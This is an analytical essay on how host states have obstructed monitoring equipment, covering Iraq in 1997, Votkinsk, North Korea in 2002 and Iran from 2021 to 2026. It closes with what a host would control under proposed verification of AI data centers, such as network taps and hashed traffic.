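The model agreement gives a state several opportunities to delay inspectors. The agency needs the state's consent to designate an inspector for that state, and the state may object when the agency proposes someone or at any time afterwards. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's board. The state must also issue visas as quickly as possible, a phrase open to dispute. Under the stricter additional protocol, an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months, and the state then has one month to issue a visa that allows repeated entry for at least a year. The state may still reject an experienced inspector without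 giving a reason.

War can keep inspectors out of a site as effectively as a host's refusal. The IAEA could not carry out its planned checks at Zaporizhzhya until September 2022, so it missed its own limit of 12 to 14 months between such checks. Two refuelled reactors stood open until then, because inspectors had to verify the fuel before the operator could restart them. The agency had recovered every picture from the plant by that time, but it still needed to visit.

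Iraq used its control of entry more deliberately in 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and then to watch for attempts to rebuild them. UNSCOM had cameras and air samplers at factories that could make either ordinary goods or weapons. On 29 October 1997, Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans on UNSCOM's staff.

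Four days later, Iraqi officials met a UN aircraft at Habbaniyah airfield and turned back two Americans returning to their jobs at the monitoring center in Baghdad, according to Butler's *Letter dated 2 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997). The other UNSCOM staff on the flight went on without them. An American from the IAEA, whom Iraq had not barred, also turned back because the agency wanted Iraq to treat it and UNSCOM alike.

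The wider dispute soon affected the air samplers. Each drew air through a cassette that staff had to change regularly and analyze in Baghdad. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, complained that Iraq had stopped a team from changing one. The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997) records that he told reporters on 7 November that some of the monitored sites could turn to chemical weapons work within days, using equipment that could make either aspirin or mustard gas. Without a fresh cassette, even an undamaged and fully powered sampler there would detect nothing, so it could work only as long as one cheap part lasted.

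Iraq denied that it had blocked anyone. Its foreign minister, Mohammed Said Al-Sahaf, wrote in a letter forwarded to the Security Council by Iraq's envoy (Hasan 1997, *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*) that Iraq had only asked the American not to enter, and that Butler was responsible because the teams had then withdrawn on his instructions. This defense is weak, since a state that chooses who may service the equipment can end up deciding whether it is serviced at all. But it shows how a host can stop maintenance while still claiming to welcome it. Iran later used a variant of this approach when it kept the agency from replacing cameras at its Karaj workshop.

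### Custody

A host with physical custody can change what is in a camera's view without touching the camera, its battery or its line. On 5 November 1997, Butler warned the Security Council that Iraq had apparently moved "significant pieces of dual-capable equipment" out of view of the commission's cameras, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*. He thought Iraq might also be tampering with the cameras.

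Two days later, he said that some of the commission's screens had gone dark because Iraq had turned off the lights. Others now showed sandbags, and the commission could not tell whether the equipment was behind them or somewhere else. Iraq had started turning the lights back on, but according to Butler's deputy, Charles Duelfer, "there was nothing there" when it did. A battery or spare memory card could not have helped, because the cameras were still working. Today's cryptography would only have confirmed that the pictures of sandbags were authentic.

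In his letter, Al-Sahaf said Iraq feared an American attack and had moved the equipment to distant sites to protect it, as it had done in 1993, when American missiles hit an establishment called Al-Nida'. He said Iraq would return everything and invite the inspectors to check it, and would not use the equipment for anything forbidden in the meantime. He also denied any tampering with the commission's cameras. He said one had been damaged when a rocket engine exploded during a test at a site called Al-Mu'tasim, but that the explosion had damaged Iraqi cameras too.

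The fear of attack had some basis, and the United States and Britain did bomb Iraq in December 1998. The denial of tampering could also have been literally true, because a person can block a camera's view with sandbags or switch off the lights without touching the camera. The Security Council still expressed concern on 6 November that Iraq had "interfered" with the monitoring equipment, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

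The commission could not tell an honest evacuation from a dishonest one on its screens. The missing equipment included two fermenters, which are vessels for growing microbes. According to the United Nations (1997) account of a briefing on 11 November, Butler said Iraq's own figures implied that the fermenters could produce significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week. He said he did not know whether Iraq was doing so, because his inspectors could not check.

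Iraq then ordered the commission's American staff to leave, and Butler withdrew most of the others. A small team stayed to maintain the equipment and watch the screens. When asked on 13 November whether monitoring could survive in this form, Butler replied that he would be misleading reporters if he said it gave him any confidence (United Nations, 1997).

The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) gives preliminary findings from inspectors who had returned to some of the sites by mid-December. Iraq had returned the equipment there, as it had promised. The inspectors found no evidence of forbidden work at those sites or at the sites where Iraq said it had taken the equipment, and no sign of misuse apart from one possible case at a chemical facility, which they were still investigating. These findings support much of Iraq's account, but they are weaker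 evidence than an unbroken recording because they covered only some of the sites and Iraq had not supplied all the information the commission had requested about the moves.

The Soviet Union used its custody of inspectors' equipment more politely at Votkinsk, a missile plant in the Urals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The plant had assembled one of the banned types. After the treaty it assembled a permitted intercontinental missile, which left the plant inside a closed canister on a railcar. American inspectors lived beside the gate to make sure nothing banned came out.

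The United States supplied an X-ray machine called CargoScan, large enough to image a missile through its canister as the railcar passed. According to a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a memorandum the two sides signed in December 1989 authorized the equipment at the gate and the procedures for using it. By then CargoScan was in place. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised objections about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point by citing the treaty and the memorandum, but the Soviet side did not agree that the system was ready.

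On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Peterson asked for a scan, but the Soviet officials declined to move the railcar into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for eight days. On the evening of 9 March, the plant's officials announced that the railcar would leave. The Americans owned the scanner and had the railcar in their compound, but they could not scan it or stop it from leaving. Two more missiles followed without a scan later that day.

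The inspectors had a fallback in the treaty, a clause that let Peterson ask for the canister to be opened. He invoked it, and the Soviet side opened the first one so that his team could look inside. The team inspected the other two railcars by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported within days that Secretary of State James Baker had sent a personal protest to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical and procedural changes. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning railcars.

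According to the agency's history, the changes did not reduce what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. This is the American side's account, but Lifflander (2015), who worked at Votkinsk as an inspector, remembers the argument in much the same way, describing a disagreement over whether the machine was ready and calling the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The Soviet concerns may have been sincere, but the host was still able to hold up X-rays for several weeks over an unsettled question about tape storage, even though the machine's owner considered it ready.

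Votkinsk differed from Iraq more in the arrangements around the equipment than in the equipment itself. At Votkinsk, the treaty provided another way to examine a missile, and the Soviet Union honored it even while refusing the scan. The Soviet Union also had its own inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, and might have expected trouble there if it had kept CargoScan out of use for long. UNSCOM had no similar leverage to offset Iraq's control of the sites. The Security Council had imposed the monitoring, and Iraq had no inspectors in other countries' factories who could be obstructed in return.

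Custody also has the least specific legal protection in ordinary nuclear safeguards. The model agreement requires a state to report promptly if the containment around nuclear material has unexpectedly changed so that somebody could remove the material without authorization. No clause lists what an operator may not place in front of a camera lens, and it is hard to see how one could. The table compares custody with the other dependencies.

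| What the host supplies | How long the equipment can continue alone | What the inspector sees | What the host must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | "Extended periods" on batteries, with no published number of days in the IAEA's description | A status report if the link still works, otherwise silence | Cooperate in general. INFCIRC/153 has no clause on electricity, so details depend on the subsidiary arrangements |
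| Data link | Until local storage is full, which took more than about 58 days at Chornobyl in 2022 | Overdue messages, then a backlog of records when the link returns | Permit and protect transmissions under Article 14, if an additional protocol is in force |
| Servicing | Until the first part runs out or falls due for a check, 20 days in the worked example | Late visas, rejected inspectors, canceled or blocked visits | Issue visas and avoid repeated refusals of inspectors that impede inspections |
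| Custody | No time at all, because a working camera records whatever is in front of it | A dark room, sandbags, an empty space, or a railcar that bypasses the scanner | Report unexpected changes in containment, and follow any specific monitoring plan or treaty procedure |

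## Ordering the equipment out: North Korea in 2002 and Iran since 2021

North Korea in December 2002 and Iran in June 2022 told the IAEA in writing that its equipment had to be removed, whereas Iraq and the Soviet Union had obstructed foreign equipment while insisting that it was welcome to stay. Only consequences can deter such open denial, but in both cases they came slowly, and the host state had already lost much of what it stood to lose.

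### Yongbyon in December 2002

Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its graphite-moderated reactors, a type well suited to making plutonium, and the plants that served them. In return, the United States promised to arrange replacement reactors of another type. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, and used cameras and seals to monitor the freeze, but they had never had a full picture of the country's nuclear work. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's analysis in 1992 had already pointed to undeclared plutonium.

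In October 2002, the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium building the replacement reactors then suspended the heavy fuel oil shipments that were also part of the bargain, starting in December. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it would otherwise act alone.

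The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records the exchange that followed. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, replied the same day that removing the equipment unilaterally would break North Korea's safeguards agreement. He proposed that technical experts meet to plan a move from the freeze to ordinary safeguards. North Korea answered on 14 December that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States, but it asked for the agency's staff to be present to take down and collect the equipment, much as Iran would 20 years later.

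The agency saw its monitoring of the freeze as part of what the safeguards agreement already required, so it did not accept that the cameras were there only as a courtesy. It needed time to work out which devices had to stay, and it sent North Korea a list on 21 December, the same day North Korea began cutting seals.

North Korean staff first disabled monitoring equipment at a small reactor, then the next day at its cooling pond, which held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. By 24 December they had also disabled equipment at the fuel fabrication plant and at the reprocessing plant, which could separate plutonium from the rods. They turned cameras away and covered them, according to an agency spokesman in the Los Angeles Times (2002). Experts told the newspaper that North Korea could turn the rods into weapons-grade material within weeks. Joseph Biden, then a US senator, said it could have four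 or five more weapons within months if it began reprocessing.

| Date | Event | Days after North Korea unsealed the rods |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea warns the IAEA in writing | 10 days before |
| 22 December 2002 | North Korea cuts all seals and disables all cameras at the pond | 0 |
| 31 December 2002 | Scheduled departure of the last inspectors | 9 |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 19 |
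| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the Security Council | 52 |
| 9 April 2003 | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 108 |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea reports a nuclear test | 1,387 |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions | 1,392 |

The arrangement at Yongbyon worked well as a warning system. Inspectors living at the site reported the first cut seals to Vienna on the day they learned of them, and the last inspectors to leave took the cut metal seals with them. Other governments had nearly four years between the warning and North Korea's first nuclear test.

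On 6 January 2003, the IAEA's board demanded that North Korea cooperate but did not specify a penalty, according to Dawn's *UN gives another chance to N. Korea*. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told reporters that the world was "not ready to negotiate under blackmail". Four days later, as the Acronym Institute recounts, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea made its withdrawal effective the next day. It apparently counted the notice it had given in March 1993 and suspended that June, when the three months had almost run out.

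A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a state can end even a binding duty to leave cameras in place by withdrawing from the treaty. Withdrawal formally takes three months, but North Korea claimed to have done it in a day. The treaty's members issued no agreed statement on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

The Security Council did not impose sanctions over the cut seals in 2003. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's nuclear test and three years and eight months after the board's referral.

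Once North Korea cut the seals, inspectors could not tell whether the rods were still in the pond. Within days, the agency reported that it could no longer verify that the country had not diverted nuclear material. The plutonium in the test device may have come from the rods, but the cut seals do not prove it, because the agency had suspected since 1992 that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

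North Korea also had little left to lose under the bargain. The most immediate penalty available was stopping the oil shipments, but these had already ended before it tampered with any seals, so the threat of losing them could not deter it.

North Korea later traded access to Yongbyon a second time, then withdrew it again. In September 2005, in talks with five other states, it said it would abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. It agreed in February 2007 to invite the inspectors back, and in July they sealed the site again. In September 2008 it had them remove their equipment from the reprocessing plant. In April 2009 it ended all cooperation, and the inspectors took down the remaining devices and left.

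### Iran keeps the recordings

Iran began more cautiously than North Korea. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the voluntary measures of the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Grossi negotiated a temporary understanding under which the agency's cameras kept running, but Iran would release the sealed recordings only if the United States lifted sanctions as part of a return to the deal. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, describes Iran's withholding of the footage as retaliation for the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, reportedly by Israel.

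This arrangement preserved something Iran could trade. For the 471 days it lasted, the agency could not see what the centrifuge workshops were making, but expected to be able to check later.

The arrangement's weakness was that the only recordings were in Iran. In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the agency's equipment, and the agency lost data. Iran called the incident sabotage and blamed Israel. Iranian officials also suggested that the attackers might have exploited the agency's cameras, which Grossi dismissed as absurd. Iran did not let the agency install replacement cameras until December, and the agency was never certain whether the workshop had produced anything in the meantime.

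If the cameras at Karaj had been sending their pictures to Vienna, as the agency's equipment in Ukraine did, the agency would have lost only the unsent pictures in the incident. Sealing the recordings in Iran protected them from alteration, but not from an explosion or the loss of a memory card.

By the following summer the IAEA had accepted that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders of a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible sections that join them). It still thought the surviving recordings would be useful, because if Iran returned to the deal and declared how many parts it had made, inspectors could check that number against the recordings and everything else they knew.

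### Three to four weeks

On 8 June 2022, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors criticized Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three sites it had never declared. Thirty states voted in favor and three abstained. Only China and Russia voted against, according to DW's *Iran removes nuclear site monitoring cameras* (2022). Iran called the resolution "hasty" and "unbalanced".

The same day, Iran indicated that it had switched off two monitoring devices at Natanz (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*, Associated Press). It also sent the letter ordering out the 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at Khondab. The agency reported on 9 June that Iran planned to install two more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. Inspectors were therefore losing the ability to track how many centrifuges Iran made just as it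 prepared to run more of them.

The board's complaint concerned undeclared material, which falls under Iran's binding safeguards agreement. Iran responded by removing voluntary monitoring of other activities and left in place the roughly 40 cameras required by the binding agreement. This let Iran retaliate without further breaching that agreement, although Grossi said some details of what Iran meant to remove were still unclear.

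Grossi said the agency might still be able to bridge the gap in its monitoring if Iran let it reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks and kept the existing recordings under seal. He explained at a press conference that his experts knew the facilities and their production capacities, so they could estimate how much Iran might have made while nobody was recording. Beyond a certain point, the estimate would be too uncertain to use.

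The reasoning is easier to see with invented numbers. If the known workshops can make at most r rotor tubes a day and the gap lasts t days, Iran can have made at most

U = r × t

tubes that no camera recorded. At 10 tubes a day, a gap of 28 days leaves a possible 280. Inspectors could compare Iran's declaration with that ceiling and with the parts they could find. After 330 days the ceiling is 3,300, and a declaration of a few hundred tubes would tell them very little.

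The calculation also depends on r staying the same. A new workshop would raise it, and inspectors might not know the workshop existed. This was a realistic worry because Iran had opened two new workshops for centrifuge parts, at Esfahan and Natanz, while the temporary arrangement was in force. It had allowed cameras into both but had no similar obligation after June 2022.

The agency said that even if Iran returned fully to the deal, inspectors could not have full confidence that it had declared all the centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate it had produced since February 2021. They would have no reliable baseline, meaning an agreed starting count, and the deal's parties needed one to agree on how many centrifuges Iran should give up.

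One reporter objected that inspectors could establish a new baseline later. Grossi conceded that they could compare Iran's declarations and review everything thoroughly, but said the results would not be as accurate as the parties required. His warning of a "fatal blow" to the deal was therefore partly a prediction about politics. The agency could still do some checking after a long gap, but perhaps not well enough to persuade governments to lift sanctions.

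The four weeks ended in early July 2022 without a return to the deal. In March 2023, Iran agreed to allow some additional monitoring, and in May the agency reinstalled some cameras at workshops in Esfahan and put new enrichment monitors at Natanz and Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. The equipment could not show what had happened in the previous 11 months, and the agency did not get the workshop recordings. In June 2026, the IAEA still reported that it had lacked access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

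### The attacks and the end of routine inspection

Iran answered one critical resolution by expanding enrichment rather than removing cameras. In November 2024 it announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, judged that Iran could already produce more weapon-grade uranium than it could in August. Inspectors were still measuring Iran's stockpile under the binding agreement, so other states could at least see it growing.

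On 12 June 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance with that agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Esfahan. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

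As the strikes started, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time. Iranian lawmakers voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president approved the law a week later, according to UN News (2025).

Inspectors did return for a while. On 9 September 2025, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November, but not to the bombed ones. Iran Watch (2025) reported in its newsletter that the agency had by then lost continuity of knowledge about the material at the bombed sites.

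Iran controlled more than physical access to the plants. The agency could not inspect the bombed facilities or verify the uranium until Iran submitted a report on what had happened to them, according to Dawn's *Tehran rules out IAEA access to bombed nuclear sites without deal* (2025). On 11 November, Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council, according to CFJC Today, a Canadian news site.

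On 20 November, the board passed another resolution, and Iran told the agency that the Cairo agreement was over. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that, by the agency's account, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

In February 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Esfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its verification work for a second time.

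On 17 June, President Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, with IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until the final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, adds that inspectors never got into the Tehran research reactor or a nearby laboratory, although they repeatedly announced visits.

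The board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it. After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not.

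When the Council met on 27 October, Grossi called access to the sites "Iran's legal obligation", as quoted in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He also suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement. In a report on 13 November, the agency proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections and acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Grossi repeated the proposal to the board on 18 November, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported.

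On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked facilities while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The bombed sites were still closed at the start of December 2026.

### Separating removal from bombing

The agency's reports support attributing what it no longer knows about Iran to more than one cause, rather than entirely to the removal of cameras in 2022 or the bombing in 2025.

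| What the IAEA cannot establish | What first cut off the information | What has kept it from returning |
|---|---|---|
| How many centrifuges Iran has | Iran ended access to its workshops in February 2021 and removed the cameras in June 2022 | Iran has not restored access |
| How much enriched uranium remains, and where | The attacks of June 2025 stopped inspections | Iran has refused reports and access, and the attacks from February 2026 interrupted inspections again |
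| Where the new Esfahan plant is and whether it holds uranium | The bombing began on the day of the planned inspection | Iran has not given the location or allowed a visit |
| The current state of ten undamaged facilities outside Bushehr | The attacks of June 2025, and those of February 2026 after some visits had resumed | Iran has not let inspectors in |

The uranium stockpile is the clearest case. Three years after the cameras were removed, the agency could still estimate it at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, because inspectors had kept visiting the enrichment plants under the binding agreement. The count ended because of the attacks, not because the voluntary equipment was removed, and Iran's refusals have since kept inspectors from resuming it.

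Centrifuges are different, because the agency had lost track of their production long before the June 2025 strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute drew on the agency's reports about plants that inspectors had been visiting. Nobody outside Iran has an equally good count of the centrifuges that Iran may have made after February 2021 and never installed at those plants.

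While Iran had thousands of centrifuges running in known halls, a few hundred unrecorded ones in storage made little difference to how fast it could enrich uranium. Once the strikes had eliminated the known machines, any spares could determine how soon it could start again. The monitoring gap from 2021 and 2022 therefore became more serious than it had been when Iran created it. Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. That is reassuring about those plants, but it is little evidence about whether Iran has centrifuges elsewhere.

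The danger of attack also does not fully explain why Iran kept inspectors out of research reactors and laboratories that the June 2025 strikes had not touched. The Bushehr power plant site was attacked in March and April 2026, and one strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet Iran let inspectors in at the beginning of June and again that autumn. Iran may, however, consider some of the untouched sites more likely targets than Bushehr.

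### Could inspections help an attacker?

Iran's main argument is that inspectors would gather information for the next air raid. Kazem Gharibabadi, its deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November 2026 that the agency's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that he ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, an article in the newsletter Savage Minds, says Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but the article offers no evidence for the accusation.

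The argument does not depend on a leak, however. The agency reports to a board that includes the United States, and it often publishes those reports. Its June 2026 report broke the stockpile down by enrichment level. In March, Grossi had said the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Esfahan tunnels. If inspectors went in and confirmed which tunnels had survived and what was inside, an accurate report would help anyone choosing targets.

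In a joint statement to the board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States replied, like Grossi, that Iran could not suspend its safeguards obligations. They cited the agency's view that there was "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" keeping inspectors from the damaged facilities. This answers the claim that inspection is unsafe or legally impossible, but the statement does not address what might happen to the information afterwards. The omission is awkward because the United States had bombed the sites.

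The agency insists that the agreement remains in force, but Grossi has said the agency is ready to consider Iran's legitimate worries about safety and security. In February 2026, it offered to examine the design documents for the new Esfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran, so that inspectors would not need to visit the plant for that step, but Iran did not accept.

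Iran's demands only partly fit its argument that disclosing where its uranium is would be dangerous. At the November board meeting, Iran, China and Russia asked for credible assurances against further attacks, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, a report by Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster sympathetic to Iran. Such assurances would reduce the danger. Condemnation of the attacks by the agency would not, because its inspectors would still report the same findings to the same board. Iran probably does fear giving away targets, but it is also using access to obtain political concessions.

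### Monitoring as a bargaining instrument

Iran has used monitoring as leverage since 2021. Cutting access is quick and easy, and a host can do it in stages. Iran first withheld recordings, then removed voluntary equipment, and closed sites covered by its binding agreement only after the attacks. At each stage it could still cut more access or restore what it had cut. The sealed recordings also gave the other parties a reason to keep negotiating, because a deal would have let them recover much of what they had missed.

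Iran got little of what it asked for in return. The recordings did not bring an end to American sanctions, and removing the cameras in June 2022 did not discourage the board from passing further critical resolutions, including the referral of September 2026. In 2025, after negotiations failed, UN sanctions that the nuclear deal had suspended came back into force. Monitoring was only one issue in those negotiations, so its removal cannot fully explain why the sanctions returned, but it did not prevent their return.

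Iran did gain the freedom to make centrifuges without anyone counting them. That freedom may have been very useful after June 2025 if Iran has a hidden stock of them. If it has none, the lack of records hurts it, because it cannot easily prove that no stock exists, and governments planning for the worst will assume that one does. The available evidence does not show whether better monitoring would have prevented the attacks, which began while inspectors were still working in Iran and could still measure its uranium.

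Monitoring also lost value as a bargaining chip the longer Iran withheld it. Until June 2022, Iran could offer a nearly complete record apart from the losses at Karaj. Once the gap had grown past four weeks, it could offer only the old recordings, whatever new monitoring it allowed, and its own account of the period in between. North Korea could still bargain with access to Yongbyon in 2007 because inspectors can see a shutdown from the day they return. A production history is harder to offer later, since no concession can recreate what the cameras would have recorded.

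In both cases, the other side had stopped delivering benefits before the host removed the equipment. North Korea had lost its fuel oil, and Iran had lost the sanctions relief for which it had accepted the extra cameras. The board's response depended on which duties the host had dropped. North Korea disabled equipment that the agency considered mandatory, and the board referred it to the Security Council within 52 days. Iran removed only equipment it had accepted voluntarily, and the board did not refer it for more than four years. That referral was for breaches of the safeguards agreement that covered the cameras Iran had left in place.

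## What the host would control at an AI data center

Iran could withhold the IAEA's sealed recordings but could not open them unnoticed. An inspector at an AI data center would be in a weaker position under the design in Cankaya's working draft. The host would keep the evidence on its own disks without an inspector's seal, and the inspector would hold only hashes of it.

This follows from the rules the design is meant to check. Cankaya imagines the United States, China and others agreeing that developers must report their models during and after training, run only models on an approved list, and prevent uses such as fraud. Measuring how much computing a site does would reveal little about whether developers complied, so he wants evidence of every forward pass (a single run of data through a model). That evidence includes customers' questions and the model's answers, and checking it requires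 the model itself, so no host would hand all this to a rival state.

### Network taps and the gateway

A network tap can begin with a splitter, two strands of glass fiber fused so that some of the light in one passes into the other. The splitter has no electronics and needs no power, and either side can check it under a microscope. The copied light then goes to a processor that needs power to calculate hashes.

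*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, for the point where a data center connects to the outside world. The host's equipment decrypts incoming internet traffic at the edge of the site, and the gateway sits just behind that equipment, where the traffic is readable.

An answer sent to a customer passes through the gateway as a series of packets. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can fill in freely, since the host could use them to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. To produce the replacement numbers, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. The gateway also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them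 cannot carry a message. Finally, it calculates a hash of the contents of an agreed number of packets and sends only that hash toward the inspector.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, the fragment of text that a language model produces at each step. If one customer's answer is 120 tokens long and the next customer's is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The host has to keep track of which packets each hash covers, because if the inspector later picks that first hash, the host must produce exactly those 150 packets or the information needed to recreate them.

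For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host would store at most 1,260 petabytes of this plaintext a year. Even at that volume, which they call pessimistic, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. If the host encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the host must also keep the keys, so the inspector depends on the host for both the data and the means to read it.

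The inspector and the host would each own parts of the gateway, because each would need to rely on different parts. The inspector would presumably own the processor that calculates the hashes, and the host would control the equipment that forwards them.

Nobody has settled who would power the taps. Cankaya lists how to install them securely and "how to supply them with power" among his open research questions. Until someone answers these, the safest assumption is that the taps would run on the host's electricity. Cankaya also recommends filtering power lines, which he counts among the hidden channels that could carry the most data past the taps, so a host would have good reason to refuse an extra power cable that only the inspector controlled.

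If the host withdraws its cooperation, the inspector keeps the hashes it has already received. It can use them to check whether data the host produces later matches the original traffic, but it cannot read the traffic from them. If the host has deleted the data behind a hash, the inspector can show only that the host failed to produce it. Unlike a hash, a picture that the IAEA has downloaded from a Ukrainian power plant can still be viewed whatever later happens to the camera.

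All outside traffic passes through the gateway, so switching it off would disconnect the site unless the host rewired around the device. Losing the connection would hurt a site that serves customers, but a training run whose data is already in the building could probably continue. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent hidden work and only makes it harder to get the results out.

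### Why the host handles the inspector's messages

An inspector's device could leak secrets while sending correct hashes. It might send a hash a microsecond late to mean 1 and on time to mean 0, or slightly vary the color of its laser. The host would not detect this by comparing every hash with its own calculation.

Cankaya proposes passing the hashes through transceivers that the host controls. These turn the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light, which removes anything hidden in the original beam. They can also send the hashes in batches or at random times, so the timing carries no message.

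The host's transceivers could change the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the inspector's device, which compares it with what it sent. This protects integrity, because the device can detect any alteration, but it does much less for availability. If the host turns the transceivers off, the device can detect that its messages have stopped but has no other line on which to report this. Cankaya lists as unsolved the related question of what alarm channel could be secure enough when the two sides' processors disagree.

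An independent line would prevent the host from blocking the inspector's messages, but the host would also lose control over what information leaves the data center. A host could hardly allow a satellite link like the IAEA's at Chornobyl beside its most valuable models unless the messages first passed through its own transceivers, which would let it block them again. The system is therefore acceptable to the host partly because the host can cut the inspector off.

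Even the hashes can reveal some of the content. A language model chooses from about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, an inspector could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up which token each hash represented. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip, working for a month, could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

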